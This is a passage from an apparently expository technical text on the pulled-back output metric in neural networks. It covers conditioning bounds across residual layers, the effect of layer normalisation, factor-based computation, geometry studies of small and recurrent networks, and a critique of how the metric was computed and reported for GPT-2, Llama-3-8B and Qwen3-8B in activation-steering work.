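so that ρ = 0.5. Each layer reinforces a change in the first number and halves a change in the second. If the activation is (0, 0), it stays there through both layers, and the three tokens keep their probabilities of 1/3. The model has no final normalisation, so the recursion starts from *H* itself:

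$$G^{(2)}=H=\begin{pmatrix}2/9&-1/9\\-1/9&2/9\end{pmatrix}$$

$$G^{(1)}=A^\top HA=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&-1/12\\-1/12&1/18\end{pmatrix}$$

$$G^{(0)}=A^\top G^{(1)}A=\begin{pmatrix}9/8&-1/16\\-1/16&1/72\end{pmatrix}$$

| Metric | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue | Condition number | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G^{(2)}$ | 0.333 | 0.111 | 3 | – |
| $G^{(1)}$ | 0.515 | 0.0404 | 12.7 | 27 |
| $G^{(0)}$ | 1.129 | 0.0104 | 109 | 243 |

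At the final representation, a change of 0.1 in the first number has the same squared length under the metric as a change of 0.1 in the second. Two layers earlier, the change in the first number has 81 times the squared length of the change in the second, because each of the two layers triples the first number relative to the second. Together they stretch a change in the first number by a relative factor of 9, and squaring that gives 81. The output is the same in both cases.

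The first backward step multiplies the condition number by only 4.2, although the bound allows 9. To reach the bound, *A* would have to stretch the most sensitive direction by the full 1.5 and shrink the least sensitive one by the full factor of 2. But the eigenvectors of *H*, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at 45 degrees to the axes, so *A* stretches one component of each and shrinks the other. After that step, the most sensitive direction is only about 10 degrees from the first axis, so the next backward step multiplies the condition number by 8.5, much closer to the bound. If layers keep stretching the same directions, the metric's most sensitive direction soon aligns with the direction they stretch most, and the condition number then grows at nearly the maximum rate.

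### How many directions matter

The condition number compares only two eigenvalues. To limit the loss of sensitive directions more broadly, Wang and colleagues use the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 768 if all 768 eigenvalues are equal and 1 if a single eigenvalue is the whole trace. The proof again uses the longest and shortest stretches that *A* can produce. Going back one layer multiplies the trace by at least (1 − ρ)² and the largest eigenvalue by at most (1 + ρ)², so

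$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G^{(\ell)})}{\gamma_{\max}(G^{(\ell)})} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\right)^2 \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G^{(\ell+1)})}{\gamma_{\max}(G^{(\ell+1)})}$$

The effective rank reported for GPT-2 is a different count, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues. It is never smaller than the trace ratio, so the lower limit also applies to it. In the toy model, the trace ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.08 to 1.01, and the entropy count falls from 1.75 to 1.30 to 1.05. Both end close to 1, although the model has two directions.

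The lower limits in this example, 0.15 and 0.016, are useless because neither count can be less than 1. The inequality is more informative when many directions matter and ρ is small. If the trace ratio is 100 at one layer and ρ is 0.1, the ratio is at least 67 one layer earlier. If ρ is 0.5 at each layer, the lower limit is 11 one layer earlier and about 1 two layers earlier.

### Why the bounds are not predictions

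If the earlier of the two toy layers were diag(0.5, 1.5) instead of diag(1.5, 0.5), it would shrink the number that the later layer stretches, and the two layers together would multiply every step by 0.75. The metric at the start would then be 0.5625*H*, with condition number 3, the same as at the end. The bound would still be 243, because it depends only on the size of *B*, not on which directions *B* stretches.

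A layer can also reduce the condition number, and raise the trace ratio, by up to the same factor of ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))². Over a long stack of layers, conditioning can therefore worsen, stay level or improve towards the input, and the bounds limit only how much it changes per layer.

In the first version of their preprint, Wang and colleagues describe their GPT-2 results as consistent with the exponential depth bound, since the condition number grows by about nine per cent per layer towards the input. The bound itself grows that slowly only if ρ is about 0.02, which would mean that a change in any layer's input changes that layer's output by at most a fiftieth as much. That is hard to believe of a working layer. If ρ is larger, the observed growth is far below the bound, but zero growth would also satisfy it. The results therefore fit the bound but give little support to the idea that depth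 itself drives the conditioning.

### Layer normalisation and the directions it removes

The first version (May 2026) also offered a cause. It attributed the growing ill-conditioning mainly to layer normalisation, an operation that appears in every transformer layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the activation's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The activation (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and becomes roughly (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Adding 1 to every number gives (2, 3, 7), which leads to the same result, and so does doubling every distance from the mean, which gives (−1, 1, 9). Layer normalisation therefore removes two directions of change, a common shift and a rescaling around the mean. (A small constant in the denominator makes the second removal slightly incomplete in practice.)

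The revised preprint shows that the skip connection prevents the metric from losing rank steadily towards the input. If each layer removed two more directions, a dozen layers would remove about two dozen.

In GPT-2 and most later models, the normalisation sits inside $F_\ell$, before the attention or feedforward computation. Take a direction *v* that this normalisation removes. The rest of $F_\ell$ works from the normalised activation, so its output doesn't respond to *v*, and *Bv* = 0. The whole layer then gives

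$$A v = v + Bv = v$$

The skip connection carries the step to the next layer at full size. The step has no effect on the output only if *v* also has no effect when applied one layer later.

By the recursion, $v^\top G^{(\ell)}v$ is the squared length of *Av* at the next layer, so *v* is a zero-eigenvalue direction at layer ℓ exactly when *Av* is one at layer ℓ + 1. If *A* is invertible, as it must be when ρ is below 1, it maps the first set of directions one to one onto the second, so the two have the same dimension. A transformer layer usually has two skip connections, one around attention and one around the feedforward part, and the argument applies to each separately.

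Unlike the other normalisations, the final one has no skip connection around it, so it permanently removes the common shift and the rescaling. The recursion carries this loss back to every earlier layer. The common shift is the same direction throughout the network, so twelve layers that are each insensitive to it still account for only one zero eigenvalue.

The correction doesn't affect the recursion, either bound or the metric itself, but it invalidates the first version's explanation of why steering works at some layers and fails at others. It also changes the meaning of one of that version's measurements, in which it counted 7 null directions at layer 11 of GPT-2 and 62 at layer 3. The number of exact null directions can't increase like this if the layers are invertible, so most of the extra ones must have nonzero eigenvalues that fall below the numerical cut-off.

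Small eigenvalues can accumulate even without normalisation. The toy model, which has no normalisation, went from 3 small eigenvalues to 109, and none was zero at any stage. The revision therefore treats near-null directions separately from exactly null ones. The distinction matters little when choosing a steering step, since a long push along either kind of direction may do almost nothing to the output. It matters considerably when explaining the network, because near-null directions that arise without normalisation must come from what the attention and feedforward computations do to particular directions.

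### Tracking a factor instead of the metric

Pehle and Slotine point out that the recursion doesn't require the metric itself. Any positive-definite matrix *M* has a factor *R* with *M* = *R*ᵀ*R*, and the Cholesky factorisation finds one that is triangular. Pulling *M* back through a layer gives

$$A^\top MA = A^\top R^\top RA = (RA)^\top(RA)$$

so it is enough to multiply the factor by *A* once. In the toy model, the factor of *H* and the factor one layer earlier are

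$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.471&-0.236\\0&0.408\end{pmatrix}, \qquad RA=\begin{pmatrix}0.707&-0.118\\0&0.204\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the second on the left by its transpose gives $G^{(1)}$. In general *RA* is no longer triangular, but the identity still holds.

Working with the factor has two numerical advantages. First, a metric computed as the product of the factor and its transpose can have negative eigenvalues only through rounding, whereas errors in a metric that a program updates directly can build up until some eigenvalues turn negative. Second, the factor is much better conditioned. Its singular values are the square roots of the metric's eigenvalues, so a metric with condition number 10⁸ has a factor with condition number 10⁴. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, which is enough for this factor but not for this metric.

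The factor *R* can also be much smaller than the metric. If the output has *k* components, *R* has *k* rows and *d* columns once it is carried to an activation with *d* numbers. For the eight-category output (seven weekdays and "other"), *R* is 8 × 4,096 at a layer where the metric is 4,096 × 4,096. With a full vocabulary, *R* is no smaller than the metric, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has numbers.

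Pehle and Slotine had another purpose in mind. Their subject is the optimisation of systems made of modules, and the metrics they build are for a module's parameters. A linear layer with weights *W* and input *x* shows the connection to activations. Changing the weights by Δ*W* moves the layer's output by Δ*W x*, so if *G* is the metric on that output, the squared length of the weight change is

$$(\Delta W\,x)^\top G\,(\Delta W\,x)$$

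The weight metric is thus built partly from the activation metric. In their work, the recursion appears as the condition that two modules can be joined only if the metric on the first module's output equals the pullback of the metric on the second module's output.

For training, Pehle and Slotine add a diagonal matrix *D* to the pullback in each layer's weights, which makes the sum invertible, much as ε*I* does for *G*. The Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of an easily inverted matrix plus a low-rank one, then lets them solve a system with one row per output instead of inverting a matrix with one row per weight. For a classifier with ten classes, that is a 10 × 10 system, however many weights the layer has. The total work grows as *nk*² + *k*³ for *n* weights and *k* outputs, compared with *n*³ for direct inversion. The same algebra would apply to (*G* + ε*I*)⁻¹*q* in steering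 when the output has few categories, but Pehle and Slotine propose it only for training, as an alternative to natural gradient descent.

### Pulling a hidden layer's metric back to the inputs

Researchers also chain the Jacobians of the layers *before* an activation. Let *K* be the Jacobian of an activation *h* with respect to a few input variables, such as the position and orientation of an object in an image. *K*ᵀ*K* gives the squared distance that *h* moves when those variables change slightly, using the flat metric at the hidden layer. With two input variables, *K*ᵀ*K* is a 2 × 2 matrix, so a researcher can plot it at every point of a set of inputs and compare layers to see where the network stretches, squeezes or bends that set.

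This matrix measures separation at the hidden layer, regardless of its effect on later layers. We would need *K*ᵀ*GK* to measure the resulting change in the output, but it covers only the directions in which the chosen inputs can move the activation. *G* covers all *d* directions, including those that no input would produce, and a steering vector may well have components in some of them.

The theory of such pullbacks began with random weights. In a very wide layer with independent random weights, nearly every small step that the inputs can cause grows or shrinks by about the same factor. If the weights into each unit have a total variance of σ² and the units apply a function φ, a layer multiplies the squared length of the step by about

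$$\chi = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi'(z)^2\right]$$

where the average is over the inputs *z* that the units receive. With χ below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the network. With χ = 1.5, a small step becomes about 7.6 times as long after ten layers.

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole and colleagues combined this kind of average with Riemannian geometry to follow whole curves of inputs through random networks. When χ is above 1, a curve's length grows exponentially with depth. Because units such as tanh have bounded activations, the growing curve has to fold back on itself repeatedly, and its total curvature also grows exponentially with depth but not with width. The networks were untrained and had no skip connections. The theory, in which the stretching is the same everywhere, provides a baseline for judging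 what training adds.

### What training does to a set of inputs

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) begins with a network of three hidden units. The network takes a point on a circle as input and learns to output 1 for angles in one half and −1 for angles in the other. After training, but not before, the hidden units stretch the circle around the two boundaries between the halves.

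A single unit shows how this happens. Let its activation be tanh(3 sin θ), with boundaries at θ = 0° and 180°. By the chain rule, the activation's rate of change with θ is the product of cos θ, the weight 3, and the slope of tanh. At the 0° boundary the product is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. At 30° the unit is close to saturation, so the slope has fallen to 0.18 and the product is 0.47. At 90°, in the middle of the class, the product is zero. One degree of angle moves the activation more than six times as far at the boundary as at 30°. This is useful for a network that only has to report which half of the circle the input is in.

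*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) extends this to two angles. The pairs of angles form a torus, a surface that wraps round in both directions. Each angle counts as "on" in one half of its circle and "off" in the other, and the network has to apply a logical function such as AND (both on) or XOR (exactly one on). The task has a continuous part, turning each angle into on or off, and a discrete part, applying the logical function to the results.

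For AND in a linear network, the course of training has an exact solution. The network learns a single quantity, sin θ₁ + sin θ₂, whose gradient with respect to the two angles is *c* = (cos θ₁, cos θ₂). As in the earlier theory, the hidden layer's metric starts out uniform if the layer is wide and the weights are random. As training proceeds, a multiple of *cc*ᵀ comes to dominate the metric.

The matrix *cc*ᵀ has rank one. It is largest where both angles are at a boundary and zero where both are in the middle of their classes. Although a linear network can't compute AND exactly, it is already most sensitive at the class boundaries, as it should be.

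The non-linear networks had four tanh units in the hidden layer. The metric that Brandon and colleagues pulled back from the hidden layer was large near the on/off boundaries of the individual angles, while the metric from the output was large near the boundaries of the final answer. With AND, for example, switching the first angle on doesn't change the answer if the second is off. The hidden layer still stretches the torus at that crossing, but the output doesn't. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layer would wrongly conclude that the network's output is sensitive there.

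Brandon and colleagues interpret these results as a division of labour in which the early layer makes the inputs discrete and later computation applies the logic. However, the task does not require this separation between layers, which depends on the architecture. They trained XOR networks with one and with two hidden layers, and both did about equally well. In the two-layer network, the first layer's metric showed the simple on/off pattern, while the one-layer network mixed discretisation and logic in a single, more complicated pattern.

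They also withheld a block of angle pairs from training and compared networks with 100 hidden units that started from small or large random weights. Networks with small initial weights learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs and answered correctly on the withheld block. Their hidden representation of the torus had sharp peaks of positive curvature, as on a sphere, near the class centres where the circles fold over. Networks with large initial weights kept mostly random projections of the inputs, so their representation stayed nearly flat, and they failed on the withheld block. The initial weights affect both the geometry and the generalisation, so the comparison doesn't show that the curvature itself helps.

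Adding more noise to the angles during training weakened the stretching at the boundaries and made the outputs change more gradually across them. The outputs closely followed the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign given that amount of noise. In these small networks, then, the size of the metric at a boundary reflects how confidently the network can tell which side an input is on.

### Layers in time

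A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly while its input changes, so time steps take the place of layers. Pellegrino and Chadwick write the change of its state *x* as a differential equation, $\dot x = f(x, u(t))$, where *u* is the input. Let *K* now be the derivative of the state with respect to the input variables. Over a short time Δ*t*, it changes according to

$$K_{t+\Delta t} \approx (I + \Delta t\,J_f)\,K_t + \Delta t\,C_t$$

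where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of *f* with respect to the state and $C_t$ is the direct effect of the input variables at that moment. The first factor has the same form *I* + *B* as a residual layer. The second term is new, because a recurrent network keeps receiving input along the way. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if the inputs vary in *m* ways, the states lie on a surface with at most *m* + 1 dimensions, the extra one being time.

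In the first experiment, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one matters, then has to report whether that signal is positive or negative. At first, the metric is about equally large for both signals. By the time the network answers, the component for the irrelevant signal has shrunk considerably and the state has almost stopped changing over time, so only one of the three eigenvalues is still large. Space along the relevant signal has stretched around zero, where the correct answer flips. Switching the cue makes the network compress the other signal instead.

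The second experiment tests memory. The network receives two angles one after the other and, after a variable delay, has to reproduce them in the same order. It could do this by keeping the torus of remembered angles in a fixed shape and rotating it so that the output weights pick up one angle at a time, or by changing the shape to shrink whichever angle isn't currently needed. The trained networks did both. The torus formed while the angles came in, kept its shape during the delay, and shrank during recall along the angle that was not being reported. With more items to remember, the state lay on a torus with one dimension per item.

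A small value of *K*ᵀ*K* is also weak evidence that information has been lost. During recall, while the network outputs the first angle, its state barely separates different values of the second, yet it then outputs the second correctly. The later steps must be expanding differences that the earlier steps had compressed. In a language model, a hidden layer could hold two inputs very close together while the layers after it respond strongly to the small difference. Only a metric that includes those later layers, as *G* does, would detect this.

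Pellegrino and Chadwick name two limits of their analysis. Networks with different connections can have the same metric, so the geometry doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it. They also computed each surface for one fixed sequence of random noise, and how the surfaces vary between sequences is still unknown. In both 2025 studies, the researchers chose the tasks' relevant variables, such as a pair of angles. With ordinary text, these variables aren't specified in advance, so researchers must also work out which ones to follow.

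## Computing the metric in a large model and reading its spectrum

*G* covers every direction of an activation, so nobody has to decide in advance which variables matter in a piece of text, but computing it takes a lot of work. Each backward pass through the layers above *h* gives one row of *J*, so GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, needs 768 passes. Llama-3-8B needs 4,096 passes through a model about 65 times as large, which is several hundred times as much work. Recomputing the metric at every step of a 30-step steering run on Llama-3-8B takes about 123,000 passes for a single prompt.

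Wang and colleagues say that forming *G* in an 8-billion-parameter model would take too much memory and time. Memory shouldn't be the obstacle, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes only 67 megabytes in single precision. The time required depends on how many metrics a researcher needs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four models, the largest being Qwen3-14B, on 96 prompts. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes 1,000 exact Jacobians for every layer of models with a width of 4,096, although each covers only one layer. An exact metric is therefore practical to compute once per prompt in a small study, but not at every step of a large steering experiment.

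### Multiplying by the metric without forming it

Most uses of *G* need only its product with a vector *v*. Since *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*, a program can apply *J*, *H* and *J*ᵀ to *v* in turn, without storing *J* or *G*.

It starts with *Jv*, the change in the final representation per unit step along *v*. Wang and colleagues estimate it by nudging the activation both ways:

$$Jv \approx \frac{f(h+sv)-f(h-sv)}{2s}, \qquad s=10^{-4}$$

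This takes two partial forward passes, which run only the layers above *h*. Nudging in both directions cancels the second-order error, so the remaining error shrinks with the square of *s*. Forward-mode automatic differentiation would give *Jv* exactly in a single pass, but it conflicts with fused kernels, the GPU routines that combine several operations to make large models faster.

The next step multiplies the result, *x* = *Jv*, by *H*. Wang and colleagues keep the 1,000 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute

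$$Hx \approx \sum_{i=1}^{1000}\tilde p_i\,(w_i-\bar w)\,\big((w_i-\bar w)\cdot x\big)$$

where $\tilde p_i$ are the rescaled probabilities and $\bar w$ is now the average row under them. The last step multiplies *u* = *Hx* by *J*ᵀ. This is the gradient of *u*·*f*(*h*) with *u* held fixed, so one partial backward pass gives it exactly.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) computes the same kind of product in ten models with roughly one to nine billion parameters, but avoids two of the approximations. It uses exact derivatives for *Jv*, which requires slower, unfused attention, and it keeps the whole vocabulary. If *u* is now the vector of changes in the token scores, multiplying it by the Fisher matrix replaces each entry $u_i$ with $p_i(u_i-\sum_j p_ju_j)$, which can be computed without building the matrix. For Llama-3-8B,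 going from λ to all 128,000 scores takes about half a billion multiplications, while sending one token through the model takes about eight billion, so the cut-off at 1,000 tokens saves little computation.

Discarding low-probability tokens can also remove a larger share of the metric than of the probability. Suppose the top token has probability 0.998, the other 999 retained tokens share 0.001, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the last 0.001. The retained tokens hold 99.9 per cent of the probability. But *H* depends on how the scores of the unlikely tokens move relative to the top token's score, and half of the unlikely tokens' probability has been discarded. If the discarded tokens' rows are about as far from the top token's row as the retained ones are, about half of the trace is lost too.

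### Finding the leading directions

Inverting the metric *G* or describing its spectrum requires its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. A randomised decomposition finds the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors using only products of *G* with vectors. Multiplying a random vector by *G* stretches it most along the leading eigenvectors, so the products of *G* with enough random vectors span almost the same space as those eigenvectors.

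Wang and colleagues aim for 50 eigenvectors and use 20 extra random vectors as a margin. The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 70 random vectors and multiply each by *G*.
2. Turn the 70 results into perpendicular vectors of length one, the columns of a 4,096 × 70 matrix *Q*.
3. Multiply each column of *Q* by *G* and form the 70 × 70 matrix *T* = *Q*ᵀ(*GQ*).
4. Average *T* with its transpose to remove small asymmetries, then compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
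5. Keep the 50 largest eigenvalues. For each eigenvector *z* of *T*, the vector *Qz* approximates an eigenvector of *G*.

*Finding structure with randomness* (2009), the standard reference for the method, recommends five extra vectors in ordinary cases and up to as many as the target rank when accuracy is critical, so 20 is fairly generous. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, it advises multiplying by the matrix several more times before building *Q*. When the basic version's error is ten times the smallest possible, one further round reduces it to about 2.2 times. *Randomized Dimension Reduction with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) adds that these rounds can be numerically unstable on ill-conditioned matrices unless the program makes the vectors perpendicular again each time. This warning applies to *G*. Wang and colleagues skip these rounds and rely on the eigenvalues falling quickly.

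### What it costs

The decomposition needs 140 products, 70 for the random vectors and 70 for the columns of *Q*. Each product takes two partial forward passes and one partial backward pass, so the decomposition takes 280 forward and 140 backward passes. Wang and colleagues estimate roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents, which appears to leave out the backward passes. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not for weights takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 420 is a better estimate. They say each of the 30 steering steps adds about two passes. That brings the corrected total to around 480, which still fits their summary of a few hundred passes.

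In total, their experiments took 31.4 GPU-hours for 600 cases on GPT-2 Small and 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases on Llama-3-8B, where a case is one prompt at one layer. The exact method on GPT-2 Small took about twice as long per case as the approximation on the much larger Llama-3-8B. Mudarisov and colleagues used 32 texts of 512 tokens and needed between 0.8 and 6 GPU-hours per model to compute all their statistics on one dataset.

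### Regularising the inverse

The term ε*I* added to make *G* invertible is called a ridge. No single ε suits every layer and prompt, because the scale of *G* varies between them. For example, when the model assigns nearly all its probability to one next token, all the eigenvalues shrink, and a ridge that was negligible on another prompt can be much larger than they are.

Changing the units of the activation has a similar effect. Take a metric with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, a concept covector *q* = (1, 1) along its two eigenvectors, and ε = 0.01. The regularised solution is about (0.99, 50), almost entirely along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. Now multiply every activation by 10, so that the eigenvalues become 0.01 and 0.0001 and *q* becomes (0.1, 0.1). The model behaves exactly as before, so the solution should become ten times as long and keep its direction. But if ε stays at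 0.01, the solution is about (5, 9.9), which has a quite different direction.

Wang and colleagues set ε to the median positive eigenvalue, so it also falls by a factor of 100 and the direction doesn't change. Setting ε to any fixed fraction of the mean or largest eigenvalue would also preserve the direction, so this argument supports scaling ε with the spectrum but doesn't justify choosing the median.

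The ridge also introduces a bias. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ, it multiplies the exact solution by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\varepsilon}$$

A direction with γ = 100ε keeps 99 per cent of its component, one with γ = ε keeps half, and one with γ = ε/100 keeps about one per cent. Wang and colleagues prove that the total error is at most $\varepsilon\lVert q\rVert/(m(m+\varepsilon))$, where *m* is the smallest positive eigenvalue, and conclude that the bias is controlled when ε is small compared with the smallest eigenvalue that matters. Their own choice of ε meets this condition only if the eigenvalues that matter are all in the upper half of the spectrum. When ε is much larger than *m*, the bound is about $\lVert q\rVert/m$, the maximum possible length of the exact solution, so it guarantees almost nothing.

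This bias is worth accepting because the ridge limits how much errors in the metric can change the solution. If the computed metric is wrong by at most η in spectral norm, the regularised solution changes by at most $\eta\lVert q\rVert/(\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\eta))$. With η at a tenth of ε, that is 0.11 ‖*q*‖/ε. Without a ridge, the smallest eigenvalue takes the place of ε, and any realistic error in an approximate metric exceeds it, so the bound no longer holds.

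The same rule has different effects on the small and large models. On GPT-2 Small, the median comes from the full spectrum of up to 768 eigenvalues. On the 8-billion-parameter models, it comes from the 50 retained ones, so it lies near the 25th largest out of 4,096. Wang and colleagues also solve for the direction inside the retained subspace, which contains the most sensitive directions. The inverse of a metric gives most weight to the least sensitive directions, so the approximation leaves out many of those that the exact formula would weight heavily.

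### Freezing the Jacobian

Both *J* and *H* change as steering moves the activation. On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues recompute everything at each of the 30 steps. On the larger models they run the decomposition once, at the starting activation, and then use

$$G_t = J_0^\top H_t J_0$$

where $J_0$ is the Jacobian at the start and $H_t$ is the softmax Fisher information at step *t*. Since they work inside the retained subspace, it is enough to know how $J_0$ maps the 50 retained directions. Each update then requires only a new set of token probabilities and one backward pass for the current covector *q*.

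One reason they give for this is that recomputing the Jacobian took about 30 times as much computation. They also say that recomputing was less accurate, because the errors in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date Jacobian, but they give no figures for the comparison. This explanation is plausible because each new decomposition draws new random vectors and picks a slightly different subspace, so the steering direction can jitter from step to step. Reusing the same random vectors would reduce the jitter, and an exact Jacobian would avoid it.

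Freezing the Jacobian also introduces errors. The covector comes from the current activation, but the metric uses the Jacobian from the starting activation, so the mismatch between them grows over a long trajectory. Directions outside the initial subspace stay excluded, even if the output becomes sensitive to them.

Freezing also weakens the argument for approximating at all. An exact Jacobian computed once per case would take 4,096 backward passes, roughly ten times the cost of the randomised decomposition. That is expensive for hundreds of cases but quite possible for a few dozen, which would be enough to measure how much accuracy the approximation loses. (Learned encoders, which belong with the choice of a path, replace the Jacobian altogether.)

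### Distance from the nearest flat metric

A flat metric needn't be the identity, because multiplying every length by the same number doesn't affect which direction is cheapest. The fair comparison is between *G* and the multiple *cI* that comes closest to it. Measure the difference by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a symmetric matrix this equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so

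$$\lVert G-cI\rVert_F^2=\sum_i(\gamma_i-c)^2=\sum_i\gamma_i^2-2c\sum_i\gamma_i+dc^2$$

The best *c* is the average eigenvalue. Substituting it and dividing by $\lVert G\rVert_F^2$ gives

$$\min_c\frac{\lVert G-cI\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\mathrm{PR}(G)}{d}},\qquad \mathrm{PR}(G)=\frac{\left(\sum_i\gamma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\gamma_i^2}$$

PR is the participation rank, which is exactly *k* when *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The three-token model's metric has eigenvalues 1/3 and 1/9 at the final representation, so its participation rank is 1.6 out of 2 and its deviation from flatness is 0.45. Two layers earlier, the eigenvalues are 1.129 and 0.0104, so the participation rank is 1.02 and the deviation is 0.70. In a model of any width, the deviation is 0.71 if half of the directions matter equally and the other half do not matter at all.

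The participation rank squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. The effective rank uses the entropy, which gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues, so it is never lower than the participation rank.

Mudarisov and colleagues estimate the participation rank without computing eigenvalues. They draw random vectors ξ whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, ξ·*G*ξ equals the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖*G*ξ‖² equals the sum of their squares, so each vector needs only one product with *G* to estimate both sums. With *n* random vectors, the relative standard error of the estimate of the first sum is at most $\sqrt{2/(n\,\mathrm{PR})}$, which is about six per cent for a hundred vectors and a participation rank of 5. This method includes every direction, unlike a decomposition of rank 50.

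### The measured spectra

Wang and colleagues report the following medians for GPT-2 Small, from 100 prompts at each layer. The participation ranks follow from the reported deviations, using the identity above.

| Layer | Condition number | Effective rank | Share of width | Deviation from flat | Participation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 18.2 | 2.4% | 0.996 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 28.6 | 3.7% | 0.994 | 9 |
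| 9 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 116.5 | 15.2% | 0.978 | 33 |
| 11 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 131.0 | 17.1% | 0.980 | 30 |

By any of these measures, the metric's spectrum is very far from flat. The number of directions that matter also falls sharply towards the input. Effective rank varies widely between prompts. At layer 9, it ranges from 39 to 152 across the middle half of the prompts, so a typical value for the layer may be a poor guide to a particular prompt.

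The condition numbers are less trustworthy than the ranks. They depend on the smallest eigenvalue counted as non-zero, and single-precision arithmetic can't reliably distinguish eigenvalues more than about ten million times smaller than the largest. The reported values of 5 to 10 × 10⁷ exceed that limit, so unless the calculation used double precision, they may largely reflect rounding and the choice of eigenvalue threshold. That would also explain why they vary by less than a factor of two across the layers while the effective rank varies sevenfold. Wang and colleagues call the GPT-2 metric exact, but their settings list a cut-off at 5,000 tokens for this model, about a tenth of its vocabulary. If that cut-off also applied to these measurements, only the Jacobian was exact, and the smallest eigenvalues are the most likely to be inaccurate.

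For the two larger models, both with a width of 4,096, the medians are as follows.

| Model | Layer | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 4.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 4.0 × 10³ | 5.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 3.9 × 10³ | 4.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.8 × 10⁴ | 4.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2.9 × 10³ | 6.07 |

The condition number again grows towards the input, about threefold on Llama and fortyfold on Qwen. The effective rank shows no such trend on Llama. These measurements alone don't establish whether such differences explain why steering works better at some layers than at others.

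### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

The second table describes only the 50 directions that the randomised decomposition retained. Its effective ranks therefore can't exceed 50, so the procedure could not have produced values like the 116 and 131 found in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues give the effective ranks as 0.08 to 0.15 per cent of the full width of 4,096, but even if all 50 retained eigenvalues were equal, the figure would be only 1.2 per cent. The condition numbers likewise compare the largest eigenvalue with the smallest retained one, not with the smallest in the whole spectrum. The tables therefore don't show that the larger models are better conditioned than GPT-2 Small.

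Wang and colleagues justify the rank of 50 by noting that the measured effective ranks are far below it. This is circular, because they measured only the first 50 directions. Their condition numbers allow a rough check. No missing eigenvalue can be larger than the 50th, and a cut-off at 1,000 tokens allows at most 999 non-zero eigenvalues, so at most 949 are missing. As a fraction of the largest eigenvalue, their sum is therefore at most 949 divided by the condition number. With the median condition numbers, this limit is under 1 per cent at layer 6 of Qwen, 8 per cent at layer 8 of Llama and 33 per cent at layer 27 of Qwen. The limits are approximate because the randomised method tends to underestimate the 50th eigenvalue.

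The concentration in the larger models is therefore probably real, at least for the truncated metric and especially at early layers, but the effective ranks could be too low. For example, if a metric has an effective rank of 5 within the retained directions, and 949 equal directions outside them hold the remaining tenth of the total trace, the true effective rank is about 12.

Mudarisov and colleagues independently find participation ranks far below the width in all the models they plot, with no cut-off in rank, and the ranks tend to grow towards the output. Their metric covers the activations at all positions of the text instead of just one, so their values are not comparable with those in either table. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds very low rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but for a linear map that reproduces the computation from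 the input embeddings and is not weighted by the output probabilities.

Sample size can create a similar illusion. To study how much noise could protect stored activations, Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, averages the products of loss gradients over many prompts, which gives a matrix close to an average of *G*. The leading 128 directions hold 53 to 58 per cent of its trace in the GPT-2 family and over 99 per cent in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But Bell used 2,000 samples for the small models and only 200 for the large ones. A matrix built from 200 samples has at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, so its leading 128 would hold at least 64 per cent even if no direction were special. In TinyLlama and Phi-2, two newer small models measured with 2,000 samples, the share was about 58 per cent. Sample size alone can't explain the 99 per cent figure, but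 these data don't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

### Checks to run on a computed metric

The finite-difference step must be small enough to stay in the linear range but large enough not to be lost in rounding. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many large models run, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.0001 to an activation of 1 has no effect. Wang and colleagues report that their finite differences are reproducible to machine precision, but this doesn't rule out rounding errors, which can be equally reproducible. A better test is to draw two random vectors *u* and *v* and check that *u*·(*Jv*), computed from the finite difference, agrees with (*J*ᵀ*u*)·*v*, computed from the backward pass. If they disagree, the researcher should try several step sizes and choose one in a range where the result stops changing. The asymmetry of the matrix *T*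 before step 4 of the procedure also shows the size of the numerical error, with little extra computation.

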